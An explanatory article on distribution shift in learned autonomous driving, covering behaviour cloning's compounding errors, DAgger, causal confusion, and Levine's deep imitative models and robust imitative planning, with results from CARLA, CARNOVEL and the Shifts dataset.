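# Sergey Levine on distribution shift in learned autonomous driving

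## Why a car that learns by imitation fails in unfamiliar scenes

Sergey Levine is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Dwarkesh Patel introduced him in an interview as a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose AI models for robots. He and several groups of co-authors have studied distribution shift in learned driving, which means that the situations that occur when a model is in use differ from those in its training data.

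Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce the behaviour in recorded demonstrations. For a car, someone drives for some hours while a computer records, many times a second, the sensor readings and the driver's steering, throttle and braking. Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to use the recording, treats each moment as a separate example. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters until the network's predictions from the camera images match the driver's actions. On the road, the car carries out the action the network predicts. Researchers call the demonstrating driver the expert, even when it is a computer program.

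De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trace learning by imitation back to 1964. The method is appealing because nobody has to write down a formula for good driving and the car does not have to learn by trial and error in traffic. But like ordinary supervised learning, it assumes that the examples in training and in use come from the same distribution. Unlike a network that sorts photographs, a network that steers a car changes the next image it receives with every output.

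A car can leave its training data in two ways, which are often confused. The first is drift. The expert keeps to the middle of the lane, so the recording holds hardly any images taken from half a metre to the left. When the network steers slightly wrong, the car moves a little off centre, the next image looks a little less like the recorded ones, and the next prediction is a little worse. This can happen even on a street that the expert drove a hundred times. The second is an out-of-distribution (OOD) scene, a kind of scene that the training data did not cover, such as a roundabout for a car that has learned only from right-angled junctions. The car can reach the roundabout without drifting at all, in exactly the position where the expert would have been.

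The two problems need different remedies. Extra demonstrations of returning to the middle of the lane help against drift, but if they come from the same streets, they contain no roundabout. One problem can also lead to the other, as when a poor decision at the roundabout puts the car on the kerb and it drifts from there.

### Small errors that compound

The classical analysis of drift comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, who showed that errors compound and that the guaranteed limit on the extra cost of cloning grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as follows. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive, π the learned policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) and π* the expert's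 policy. Let ε be the learned policy's error rate, averaged over the situations that the expert visits. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of a drive. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.001, or one wrong action in a thousand, the extra cost over 100 steps is at most 100² × 0.001 = 10. Over 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, it is at most 1,000² × 0.001 = 1,000, so the limit grows a hundredfold when the drive is ten times as long. Since no step can cost more than 1, the car could go wrong at every one of the 1,000 steps and still be within that limit.

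The bound is tight, meaning that some problems reach it. Ross and Bagnell gave one in which the cloned policy has a total cost of (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε. Putting all of the network's error into the first step gives a simple derivation of the T²ε term. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps then becomes a 10% chance of a wrong first action. If the policy never recovers from a wrong first action, all 100 steps are lost, so the expected loss is 10 steps, which equals T²ε.

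Ross and colleagues take a less extreme example from earlier work by Kääriäinen, in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. The formula for this example applies when each item has two possible values and one mistake makes every later prediction wrong until a second mistake happens to reverse it. The table compares the expected number of mistakes in this example with the worst case and with a task in which mistakes don't affect later steps.

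| With an error rate of 0.001 per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with no effect on later steps (Tε) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Kääriäinen's sequence example | 4.7 | 284 |
| Worst case for behaviour cloning (T²ε) | 10 | 1,000 |

A cloned car will not necessarily crash. De Haan and colleagues note that careful engineering has produced good results from plain cloning, and Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018) make the same observation about cloned drivers in simulation in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*. On real roads, a small error often does no harm. The theorem shows only that a low error rate on recorded data does not guarantee a safe drive.

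Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts like behaviour cloning, with a policy that learns from the expert's own drives. The learned policy then drives the car while the computer records the situations it reaches, and the expert supplies the action he or she would have taken in each. The engineer adds these pairs to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle. In early rounds the expert may make some of the decisions during the drive, because a poor first policy would otherwise waste time in situations that a better one never reaches. After the last round, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation. By then the data include what the car sees when it is half a metre too far to the left, and the correct response.

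After enough rounds, the extra penalty over a drive of T steps is at most about uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy over the situations that the learners reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 5 and ε is 0.001, the limit is 0.5 over 100 steps and 5 over 1,000, apart from the constant. The limit now grows in proportion to the length of the drive, provided u stays small. Where a mistake can't be repaired, as on a cliff road, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

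DAgger also needs an expert who stays available, and de Haan and colleagues point out that it may not be possible to put a human driver in the dangerous situations a half-trained car encounters, so researchers have kept looking for substitutes. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues (2024) train the driving network together with a second network that predicts how the situation will change after each action. The predictions include off-course situations that no demonstration contained, and the driving network practises recovering from them. In simulation, their car stayed on course, and a cloned version scored worse on several measures. The cloned version still drove well, which the NVIDIA team attributed mainly to its robust visual features.

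### Cues that only accompany the right action

An out-of-distribution scene can cause a failure without any drift. Many patterns in a recording predict the expert's actions about equally well. Some reflect the causes of those actions, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, while others only occur at the same time as the actions. A network can rely on either kind and drive equally well as long as the road resembles the recording.

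De Haan and colleagues illustrate this with a brake light. Two networks of identical design learn from the same drives. Model A receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Model B receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both models reach a low training error, but only model B drives well on the road, because model A has learned to brake only when the light is on.

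Braking whenever the brake light is on is a bad rule, but it fits the data well. Suppose the expert brakes for three seconds and the camera takes ten images a second. The light is on in every image except the first, so the rule gives the right answer for 29 of the 30 images. It fails only on the first, when braking has to begin. When the car drives itself, no expert presses the pedal, so the light stays off and the car never starts to brake. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still uses the example and identifies the road hazard as the hidden common cause, since the hazard makes the expert brake and the braking switches on the light.

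The extra information makes the learned driver worse, and more data of the same kind may not help, because the brake light also comes on with braking in the new recordings. Switching the light on and off by hand would show that it does not cause the braking, since the expert's behavior would not change. De Haan and colleagues call this error causal misidentification, or "causal confusion" in their paper's title. They prove that, under mild conditions, a policy can predict how the expert would respond to such interventions only if it has correctly identified the causes of the expert's actions.

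"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" describes experiments that deliberately produced causal confusion, in which a network relies on something correlated with the expert's actions instead of their cause. In several standard control tasks, the previous action was added to the network's input. In the video game Pong, the network with this extra input predicted held-out expert actions better but played worse. For driving, the paper cites results by Wang and colleagues in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that also received the car's past positions scored better on held-out data (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it drove 145 units of distance against 269 and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The spreads around the collision figures are wide, and Wang and colleagues had not themselves attributed the result to causal confusion. Still, causal confusion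 would lead one to expect a network with better predictions to drive worse.

Hiding the past from the network is a crude fix, because it also removes useful information about the car's recent movement. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network to work with any subset of its inputs. Each subset represents a guess about what causes the expert's actions. To find the right guess, they either ask the expert about the situations in which the guesses disagree most, or let the different versions of the network act and compare the rewards. The first method needed far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger. Both methods need more than the recorded driving, either an expert who can answer questions or an environment in which to try things out.

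A car that has learned to brake when its brake light is on fails even on familiar roads, because its own behaviour breaks the link between the light and braking. A new scene can also break the links a network relies on. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) warn that networks which drive directly from sensor data can pick up non-causal features and become confused in out-of-distribution scenes. A hypothetical network that times its turns by the sharp corner of the kerb would work in a town of right-angled junctions, but it would lack that cue at a roundabout.

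### The CARLA simulator and its autopilot

Testing for such failures on public roads would be dangerous, so most of the experiments take place in CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues built it on a commercial game engine and described it in *CARLA* (2017). A driving program receives sensor readings from the simulator and returns steering, throttle and brake commands. The simulator then moves the car and computes the next readings. This makes it suitable for closed-loop tests, in which the program's own actions determine its next readings. The first version had two towns, one with 2.9 km of road for training and one with 1.4 km for testing, along with pedestrians, other cars and 18 combinations of weather and light. CARLA has since grown, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used six of its towns.

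CARLA also comes with an autopilot, a program that drives by fixed rules, which served as the expert in the CARLA experiments on imitative models and on robust imitative planning. Rhinehart and colleagues collected 25 hours of its driving in the training town, Town01, in more than 900 episodes of 100 seconds each, among 100 other vehicles. Filos and colleagues also used autopilot demonstrations from Town01. A program is a convenient expert because it doesn't tire and can demonstrate dangerous situations without risk to anyone. A high score in these experiments therefore means that a network has reproduced a rule-based program's driving in a simulated town, which is a narrower achievement than driving like a person.

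A test in a second town can miss the problem of out-of-distribution scenes almost entirely. Filos and colleagues report that two of the leading imitation methods, after training in Town01, completed almost all of their drives in Town02, the usual test town, where the streets were new but the junctions were of familiar kinds. On roundabouts, which Town01 lacks, the same two methods succeeded in 20% and 8% of attempts.

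### Levine's 2019 proposal

A behaviour-cloning network returns an action for every image, but the action does not indicate whether the image resembles the training data. Levine proposed to address this problem in *Imitation, Prediction, and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a talk at a 2019 workshop on autonomous driving at the International Conference on Machine Learning. According to the abstract, machine learning had transformed perception but had made little difference to the control of real robots because of "reservations about safety and reliability".

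Levine's answer starts with generative models, which learn what the data usually look like and can therefore rate how typical a new example is. In a car, they would estimate which states are "safe and familiar". A planner would use these estimates to choose among possible actions, replacing a network that turns images directly into steering commands. The car would also use the estimates to detect "unknown unknowns", situations that nobody had thought to prepare for. Levine added that such models can learn from large existing datasets, whether people or earlier control programs collected them, and that engineers can examine a model's performance on recorded data before it drives a real car. The abstract presents deep imitative models as the framework that combines these ideas. These models learn from human drivers how an expert is likely to drive, and are then used in planning.

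The proposal uses familiarity as a measure of safety, but a familiar state can be unsafe. A state is familiar if the demonstrations contain many like it, and it is safe only to the extent that the expert drove well in those states. The proposal also rates familiarity with a neural network trained on the same data as the steering network, and both networks can be wrong about a strange scene in the same way.

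## Deep imitative models: planning the path an expert would take

Unlike behaviour cloning, which imitates single actions, the framework that Levine presented in 2019 imitates whole paths. A deep imitative model takes a description of the scene and a candidate path for the next four seconds, and scores how likely the expert would be to drive that path. A planner then looks for a path that scores well and leads towards the destination. Rhinehart and colleagues first described the method in 2018 and presented a revised version at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2020.

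Cloned drivers can also take directions, but only the kinds that appeared in training, such as "turn left at the junction". An imitative model learns how the expert drives without using the expert's destination. The model receives a destination only when the car is on the road, so an engineer can change the form of the goal without retraining it.

The car repeats the following steps throughout a drive:

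1. The computer assembles a description of the scene, φ. It contains the car's recent positions, the state of the traffic light and a lidar map. Lidar measures distances with a laser, and the map is an overhead grid, 100 metres on each side, that counts the laser returns in each half-metre cell.
2. A route planner, which works like an ordinary satnav, sets waypoints along the road ahead. They show the general direction and take no account of obstacles or traffic rules.
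3. The imitative planner finds the path s that maximises log q(s|φ) + log p(G|s,φ), where G is the goal.
4. A simple feedback controller works out the steering and throttle that keep the car on this path. After a short stretch the car plans again.

The first term in step 3 is the imitation prior, the log-density that the model gives to the path. The second is the goal likelihood, which measures how well the path reaches the goal. Their sum follows from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a path, given the scene and the goal, equals q(s|φ) times p(G|s,φ), divided by the probability of the goal. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the divisor does not affect the choice because it is the same for every path.

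In about 8,000 planning rounds in Town01, the imitation prior of the chosen path averaged about 104 and the goal likelihood −4. The prior can be positive because it is the logarithm of a probability density, which, unlike a probability, can be greater than 1. A four-second path has 40 positions with two coordinates each, or 80 numbers, so a score of 104 averages 1.3 per number. If distances are in metres, a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 11 centimetres has that log-density at its peak.

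### Turning noise into paths

The density comes from a model called R2P2. Rhinehart, Kitani and Vernaza (2018), in *R2P2*, designed it to forecast where a car would go, and tested it on recordings of real driving, including about three hours of their own from northern California. It generates a path one position at a time. At each step it draws a pair of random numbers, z_t, from a standard bell curve and computes

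s_t = s_{t−1} + (s_{t−1} − s_{t−2}) + m_t + σ_t z_t.

Without the last two terms, the car would keep its present speed and direction. A neural network computes m_t and σ_t from the scene and the path so far. The correction m_t can bend the path round a corner, and the matrix σ_t determines how far the noise can push the car. At a junction, the noise in the first few steps can decide whether the path goes left or right, and the network then continues the turn. A model that could predict only a single path with a margin of error might put that path between the two roads.

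The calculation also works backwards. Given any path, one can subtract the predicted position from the actual one at each step, undo σ_t and recover the noise. Each path therefore corresponds to exactly one sequence of noise values, whose density is easy to compute. The only correction needed is for how much the network stretches or squeezes the noise:

log q(s|φ) = log q₀(z) − Σ log |det σ_t|,

where q₀ is the density of the noise. If σ_t shrinks all distances to a tenth, the same noise lands in a hundredth of the area, and the density becomes a hundred times as high. Some other generative models, such as conditional variational autoencoders, can produce plausible paths but cannot compute the exact density of a given path.

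Training raises the density the model assigns to the recorded paths. Rhinehart, Kitani and Vernaza found that this made the model cover the expert's options well but did too little to discourage bad paths, some of which ran into obvious obstacles. So they added a second term to the training objective that penalises generated paths for entering areas that resemble obstacles.

Rhinehart and colleagues also use the link between noise and paths to search for plans. The planner starts from random noise values, which already give a path that is plausible under the model. It calculates how a small change in each value would affect the total score, adjusts all the values slightly to raise the score, and repeats this until the score stops improving. Changing one noise value also moves the later positions on the path, because each step continues the movement of the one before, whereas moving a single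 position directly would leave a kink.

### Points, regions and costs as goals

The strictest goals are sets of places where the path must end. These can be points, line segments along the route or a region. For the region, Rhinehart and colleagues used a strip extending one metre to either side of the route. A path that ends outside the set has a goal log-likelihood of minus infinity, so no imitation prior can make up for it. All endpoints within a region count equally, so the imitation prior determines which one is chosen. The car kept to its lane even when the region was wider. For goal points, they added the car's current position to the set so that the car could stop.

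A softer goal puts a bell curve around a waypoint. Apart from a constant, the goal log-likelihood is −d²/(2ε), where d is the distance between the waypoint and the end of the path, and ε sets the tolerance. A Gaussian mixture averages several such curves, one for each waypoint, so the path needs to end near only one waypoint. This helps if another waypoint lies on an obstacle.

An engineer can add penalties in the same way. Given a map of potholes, the planner can subtract a penalty for every position on the path that touches one.

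Later planners have kept this division between learned driving and goals added when the planner is used. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025) trains a diffusion model on recorded driving. The model turns noise into a path through many small corrections, and guidance added during planning steers the path towards safety or a preferred driving style.

### How much to trust the waypoint

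The numbers in this example are invented, except for 104, which is a typical score. Suppose a faulty route planner places a waypoint in the oncoming lane, 3 metres from where the car should be. One plan crosses into that lane and ends exactly on the waypoint. The expert would be unlikely to drive it, so its imitation prior is only 90, but it has no deduction for distance. Another plan stays in lane and has an imitation prior of 104, with a deduction of 3²/(2ε) for missing the waypoint.

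| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that crosses to the waypoint | 90 + 0 = 90 | 90 + 0 = 90 |
| Plan that stays in lane | 104 − 4.5 = 99.5 | 104 − 45 = 59 |

With ε = 1 the car stays in its lane, and with ε = 0.1 it drives into oncoming traffic. The two plans score equally when ε is about 0.32.

Rhinehart and colleagues therefore raised ε when they tested the car with waypoints on the wrong side of the road. They tuned ε by trial, separately for the main tests, the tests with bad waypoints and the tests with potholes. They multiplied it by five if the goals often overwhelmed the imitation prior, and divided it by five if the opposite happened often.

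No value of ε is right for every situation, because the formula doesn't distinguish a mistaken waypoint from an unusual but correct one. Suppose the scores are the same as before, but the waypoint is correct and lies on a slip road that the expert rarely took. With ε = 1, the car stays on the main road and misses its exit.

### Driving in Town01 and Town02

In the 2018 version, all the methods learned from the same demonstrations and received the same inputs, which makes it easier to judge the planning method itself. The streets had no other traffic, and each method attempted ten drives to the far side of Town01, the training town.

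| Method | Drives completed without a collision | Time in the wrong lane |
|---|---|---|
| Controller that steers straight at the waypoints | 0 of 10 | 18.6% |
| Cloned driver that predicts a nearby point to steer at | 5 of 10 | 0.2% |
| Cloned driver that predicts the controls | 7 of 10 | 9.8% |
| Planner that knows only how the car can move | 10 of 10 | 9.3% |
| Imitative planner | 10 of 10 | 0.0% |

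Used alone, the controller cut across corners because the waypoints were at least 20 metres away. The planner in the fourth row had learned from the recordings how the car responds to steering, and it searched for a route clear of obstacles. It reached every destination, but nothing in its model favoured one side of the road. The imitative planner had no written rule about lanes either, but it kept to the correct lane because the expert had done so.

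The ICLR version added other vehicles. The model learned from the 25 hours of autopilot driving in Town01, cut into 60,701 training scenes. With the Gaussian-mixture goal, the car succeeded in 92% of drives in Town01 and 100% in Town02, which was not in its training data. The best earlier imitation method, a cloned driver called CILRS, succeeded in 92% of drives in Town01 and 66% in Town02. Codevilla, López and colleagues introduced CILRS in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019).

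Some of the gap in Town02 may come from the sensors, because the two cars did not receive the same information. CILRS drives from a single camera image, the car's speed and a turn command, so it has to recognise a red light in the image. The imitative model receives the state of the light directly and gets the shape of its surroundings from lidar. Town02 has different buildings and shadow patterns, which change a camera image much more than they change lidar measurements.

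Other differences favoured CILRS. Codevilla and colleagues point out that the original CARLA benchmark counts a drive as a success if the car reaches its goal, even after a collision. Rhinehart and colleagues counted only collision-free drives as successes and always chose the farthest point on the map as the destination, which made their routes longer than those in earlier work.

Codevilla and colleagues also describe a form of causal confusion that they call the inertia problem. In recorded driving, a stationary car nearly always remains still in the next moment. A cloned driver can learn to stay put because it is already stationary, and then has trouble setting off again. An imitative model could pick up the same habit, since its inputs include the car's past positions, but waypoints farther down the road favour plans that move. One version of the system strengthened this effect at green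 lights by deleting waypoints within 5 metres of the car, and at red lights it deleted those beyond 5 metres. The rule made little difference overall, apart from somewhat better stopping at red lights.

The model's success in Town02 shows that it had not merely memorised the streets of Town01, but Town02 had no new kinds of junction. CARLA's *3rd. Maps and navigation* lists only T-junctions for Town01 and describes Town02 as similar but smaller.

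### Bad waypoints and potholes

Rhinehart and colleagues then tested the car with misleading goals and, separately, with a hazard absent from its training data. Each test consisted of ten drives per town.

| Test | Town01 | Town02 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful drives, all waypoints in the wrong lane | 100% | 70% |
| Successful drives, half of the waypoints decoys | 70% | 50% |
| Successful drives, potholes on the cost map | 90% | 70% |
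| Potholes hit without the added cost | 177 of 230 | 82 of 154 |
| Potholes hit with the added cost | 10 of 230 | 35 of 154 |

When every waypoint was on the wrong side of the road, the car spent only 0.3% of its time in the wrong lane in Town01 and 3.2% in Town02. The imitation prior kept it out of that lane because the expert had never driven there. But ε had been tuned for this test, with the knowledge that the waypoints would be wrong. A car in ordinary use would have to handle both good and bad waypoints with the same value of ε.

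The decoys were copies of real waypoints, shifted at random with a standard deviation of 8 metres. Most landed where the expert would not have gone, so the planner could ignore them. The difficult ones lay on another road at a junction. Driving there is normal, so the imitation prior gave no reason to reject the wrong turn.

Ten drives are too few for precise comparisons. A car with a true success rate of 85% would complete all ten about 20% of the time and seven or fewer about 18% of the time. In the 2018 version of the paper, which used an earlier model, the car succeeded in four out of ten drives in Town01 with decoys, compared with 70% in the later version.

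Rhinehart and colleagues placed simulated potholes on the right side of the lane, about 15 metres before each waypoint. According to their project page, the training data contained no potholes. The added cost reduced the share of potholes hit from 77% to 4% in Town01 and from 53% to 23% in Town02. The car avoided them by driving closer to the centre line and occasionally crossing it, and the success rate fell to 90% in Town01 and 70% in Town02. The planner received a map of the potholes' positions, so the result shows that it can take account of a new hazard once something else has located it.

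### A score for plans, not for scenes

The car can reject a plan that scores too low, and Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that it could stop when no plan reaches a minimum score. To test whether the score separates good plans from bad ones, they made plans in 1,650 scenes that the model had not trained on. They chose the minimum using separate validation data, where they scored plans to places the expert had actually gone and set the minimum one standard deviation below the average.

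| Where the plan was meant to end | Plans accepted |
|---|---|
| The place the expert reached | 89.4% |
| A waypoint 20 metres ahead on the route | 73.8% |
| The same waypoint moved 2.5 metres off the road | 2.5% |

The test's reported recall is 97.5%, and its reported precision is 90.2%. Recall is the share of bad plans that the test rejects. It accepts 2.5% of the off-road plans, so it rejects 97.5%. Precision is the share of rejected plans that are bad. Given 1,000 plans to the expert's endpoint and 1,000 off-road plans, the test would wrongly reject 106 of the first group and correctly reject 975 of the second, so 975 of its 1,081 rejections, or 90.2%, would be correct.

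The precision depends on this even mix. If only one plan in a hundred led off the road and the rest led to the expert's endpoint, about 8.5% of the same test's rejections would be correct. The test also rejected 26% of the plans to waypoints on the route (the middle row of the table). The car normally drives towards these waypoints, so it would stop often if it stopped at every rejection.

All these tests put doubtful goals into familiar kinds of scene. The model has learned how the expert drives on ordinary streets like the one in the lidar map, so a plan that leaves the road scores badly by comparison. If the scene is a roundabout, the model has not learned how the expert drives there, and we can't tell from its score that the scene is unfamiliar.

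The reason is that q(s|φ) is a density over paths for a given scene, and for every scene the densities of all possible paths must integrate to 1. However strange the lidar map is, the model has to spread the same total over the paths, so some paths always get a higher density than others. The model assigns no density to the scene itself. To judge how familiar a scene is, as Levine proposed, a model would need a measure of how unusual φ is.

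A fixed minimum score does not solve this, because the score also depends on how predictable the driving is. If the expert's movements at a busy junction are twice as spread out in each of the 80 numbers that make up a path, typical scores there fall by 80 × log 2, or about 55, even if the junction is familiar. In an unfamiliar scene, the network may produce an unjustifiably small σ_t, and a dangerous path can then receive a high score.

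Filos and colleagues checked this in simulation by collecting 50 scenes in which a deep imitative model went on to crash and looking at its score four seconds before each accident. The score gave no usable warning. They attribute the weakness to using a single set of fitted parameters, which leaves out epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty due to a lack of data. Many settings of the network's parameters would fit the recordings from Town01 about equally well, but they could give very different scores to the same path round a roundabout. A single trained model keeps only one of these settings, so it can't show how much the scores would vary.

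## Robust imitative planning: noticing an unfamiliar scene, driving cautiously and asking for help

Filos and colleagues estimate how much the scores could vary by training several imitative models. On ordinary streets the models should give similar scores to the same path, but at a roundabout, which Town01 lacks, the scores can differ widely. Robust imitative planning (RIP) uses these differences to detect unfamiliar scenes and choose a cautious path.

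Differences between the models' scores estimate epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove. Some uncertainty would remain with any amount of data. At a familiar junction, for example, the expert sometimes turns left and sometimes right, and more recordings won't show which way the next drive will go. Well-trained models all give both turns a high density, so their scores still match. At an unfamiliar roundabout the scores differ, but a few demonstrations could bring them together.

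An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task. Each model starts from different random parameters and learns from its own random sample of the recordings, drawn with replacement, so some scenes appear several times and others not at all. Ideally, the planner would consider every setting of the parameters and weight each by how well it explains the recordings, but that calculation is infeasible for a large network. A handful of models is a rough substitute, and *Mimir* (2025) objects that training several models makes this kind of planning much more expensive to deploy. Filos and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a single network several times with random parts of it switched off.

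### Scoring a path with several models

For a path s in a scene φ, RIP takes the log-density from each of the K models and computes the variance:

u(s) = Var_k [log q_k(s|φ)].

A high variance is the sign of an unfamiliar scene. To choose a path, the planner combines the K scores into one. RIP-WCM (for "worst-case model") uses the lowest score, and RIP-MA (for "model averaging") uses the mean. The goal likelihood works as it does with a single model, so the planner maximises one of these sums:

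- RIP-WCM: min_k log q_k(s|φ) + log p(G|s,φ)
- RIP-MA: (1/K) Σ_k log q_k(s|φ) + log p(G|s,φ)

The following example uses invented scores. Three models score three plans that reach the goal equally well, so the goal likelihood does not affect the choice.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −1 | −9 | −3 |
| Model 2 | −10 | −1 | −3 |
| Model 3 | −8 | −7 | −4 |
| Lowest score (RIP-WCM) | −10 | −9 | −4 |
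| Mean score (RIP-MA) | −6.3 | −5.7 | −3.3 |
| Variance | 14.9 | 11.6 | 0.2 |

A planner that used only model 1 would choose plan A, although model 2 gives A less than a thousandth of the density it gives C. RIP-WCM and RIP-MA both choose C, which only model 3 scores highest but no model scores badly.

RIP-MA averages the log-densities rather than taking the logarithm of the average density. The latter would rank C last in the example, at about −3.2 compared with −2.1 for A and B. A single high density dominates an ordinary average, but RIP-MA is cautious because a single very low density pulls down an average of logarithms. It is still less cautious than RIP-WCM. For example, it ranks scores of −1, −1 and −8 above three scores of −5 because their mean is higher, even though their minimum is lower.

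The planner searches for the best path by gradually adjusting it, as with a single model. Filos and colleagues also tried choosing from a fixed library of 64 typical paths taken from the autopilot's driving. This was 20 times as fast and worked equally well in familiar scenes, but was of no use in out-of-distribution ones.

### When the car asks for help

An adaptive version, AdaRIP, adds an expert human driver. The car plans a path with RIP and computes the path's variance. If the variance is below a threshold, the car follows the path. Otherwise, it follows a path supplied by the expert, and the system stores the example and updates the models. Like DAgger, AdaRIP collects the expert's answers to situations that the learned driver reaches, but it requests them only when the variance is high.

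AdaRIP checks how much the models' scores vary only for the path it has chosen. In the example, plan C has a variance of 0.2, so the car would not ask for help, even though the models' scores for A and for B vary enormously. The car doesn't need help if C is safe, but the low variance shows only that the models' scores for C agree. A planner that favours agreement will tend to find such a path even in an unfamiliar scene.

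The threshold is also hard to set, because the variance depends on how narrow the models' predictions are. Suppose two models expect the car at points half a metre apart. If both use a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, their log-densities at one of those points differ by 12.5. If the standard deviation is 50 centimetres, they differ by only 0.5, so the same physical disagreement gives a variance 625 times smaller. Filos and colleagues set the threshold on validation data so that the system misses no more than a chosen share of dangerous situations.

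### New roads in CARNOVEL

To test the method, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks in CARLA. All the cars learn from the autopilot in Town01 and then face sharp or slanted turns, hills, roundabouts and a busy town. Each car drives each of the 27 routes ten times from varied starting conditions. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its destination without a collision or traffic violation. The table gives success rates and standard errors in percent.

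| | Abnormal turns (7 routes) | Hills (4 routes) | Roundabouts (5 routes) | Busy town (11 routes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single imitative model | 74 ± 11 | 70 ± 11 | 20 ± 9 | 47 ± 15 |
| Ensemble, highest score | 69 ± 9 | 75 ± 0 | 6 ± 10 | 51 ± 21 |
| RIP-MA | 84 ± 14 | 98 ± 8 | 38 ± 6 | 65 ± 23 |
| RIP-WCM | 87 ± 14 | 88 ± 13 | 42 ± 6 | 63 ± 5 |

The method in the second row is a useful control because it also uses an ensemble but scores each path by the most favourable model. It did about as well as the single model on three groups of tasks and worse on roundabouts, which suggests that RIP's advantage comes from cautious scoring and not simply from having more models.

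The standard errors are large. Only RIP-MA's lead over the single model on hills is more than twice the combined standard error, and that result comes from four routes. RIP-WCM's lead on roundabouts is close to that threshold. Both versions of RIP did better than the single model in all four groups, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. There isn't enough data to tell which version is better. On abnormal turns, RIP-MA completed more drives than the single model but committed more infractions per kilometre (7.86 against 5.56 in the paper's units).

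According to the abstract, RIP outperformed all the baselines. In the busy town, however, a driver with privileged information succeeded in 65.5% of drives, against 64.5% for RIP-MA. That difference is far too small to matter, and the privileged driver completed no more than 5% of drives in any of the other groups. It gets the state of the scene directly from the simulator, so it does not have to recognise other cars with sensors.

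The paper gives two different figures for the single imitative model's success rate at roundabouts, "almost 0%" in the text and 20% in the table. Going by the table, RIP-WCM roughly doubled the success rate but still failed in 58% of its roundabout drives.

RIP also did better on nuScenes, a set of recordings of real traffic, where the task was to predict a path rather than control a car. On the Boston recordings, the average distance between the predicted and actual paths fell from 3.64 metres with the single model to 3.29 metres with RIP-WCM. Filos and colleagues could not choose how scenes were split between training and testing, so the result shows better predictions on new recordings but does not isolate the effect of distribution shift.

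Unfamiliar road shapes are only one kind of shift. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested newer prediction models on real recordings. In one test, they took the scenes with the most road users that had no bearing on the car's behaviour and deleted those road users. The predictions should have stayed the same, but the error at the end of the path rose by about 21% for Wayformer, which had the lowest such error of the four models on familiar scenes. CARNOVEL has no comparable test of whether a planner depends on irrelevant road users.

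### Warnings before a crash

Filos and colleagues gave RIP the test that the single model had failed, using 50 scenes in which a car planning with RIP later crashed. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning sign four seconds before the crash.

The single model's crashes in CARNOVEL are consistent with its 97.5% recall on off-road goals. In the recall test, Rhinehart and colleagues made the planner aim for a point off a familiar kind of road, and the resulting path scored badly. In CARNOVEL, the planner could search for a high-scoring path, and in an unfamiliar scene such a path may lead into a wall.

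Testing a detector only on scenes that end in a crash can show how often it fails to warn, but not how often it warns when nothing is wrong. Filos and colleagues plot the accuracy of the warnings at different thresholds but report no false-alarm rate. That rate matters for AdaRIP because a car that checks its plan once a second and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks would ask for help every 100 seconds on average.

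They tested AdaRIP on four of the tasks where RIP did worst, with up to three demonstrations, and the success rate rose with the number of demonstrations. The CARLA autopilot stood in for the human helper. The autopilot is always ready to supply a path immediately, whereas a person in the driver's seat may need several seconds to understand the scene and take over. The experiment shows that the models can learn from demonstrations requested in this way, but it does not test a handover to a person.

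Filos and colleagues acknowledge that AdaRIP learns inefficiently and is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new examples damages what a network learned earlier. A car could therefore get better at roundabouts but worse at ordinary junctions. They leave both problems to later work.

### Ensembles on real recordings

A year later, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) tested detection on a larger scale in *Shifts*, which published 600,000 ten-second scenes recorded by Yandex's self-driving cars. Two of the team, Yarin Gal and Panagiotis Tigas, had also worked on RIP. The models learned to predict the paths of vehicles in Moscow in dry weather, and the final test added rain, snow and scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. Malinin and colleagues adapted RIP-MA to this task and gave each scene an uncertainty score.

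The score hardly distinguished shifted scenes from familiar ones. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, was between 49% and 53%, where 50% is chance. Ensembles of five models did no better than single models. Yet the shift did affect the predictions, and one five-model ensemble's average error rose from 1.03 metres on familiar scenes to 1.30 metres on shifted ones.

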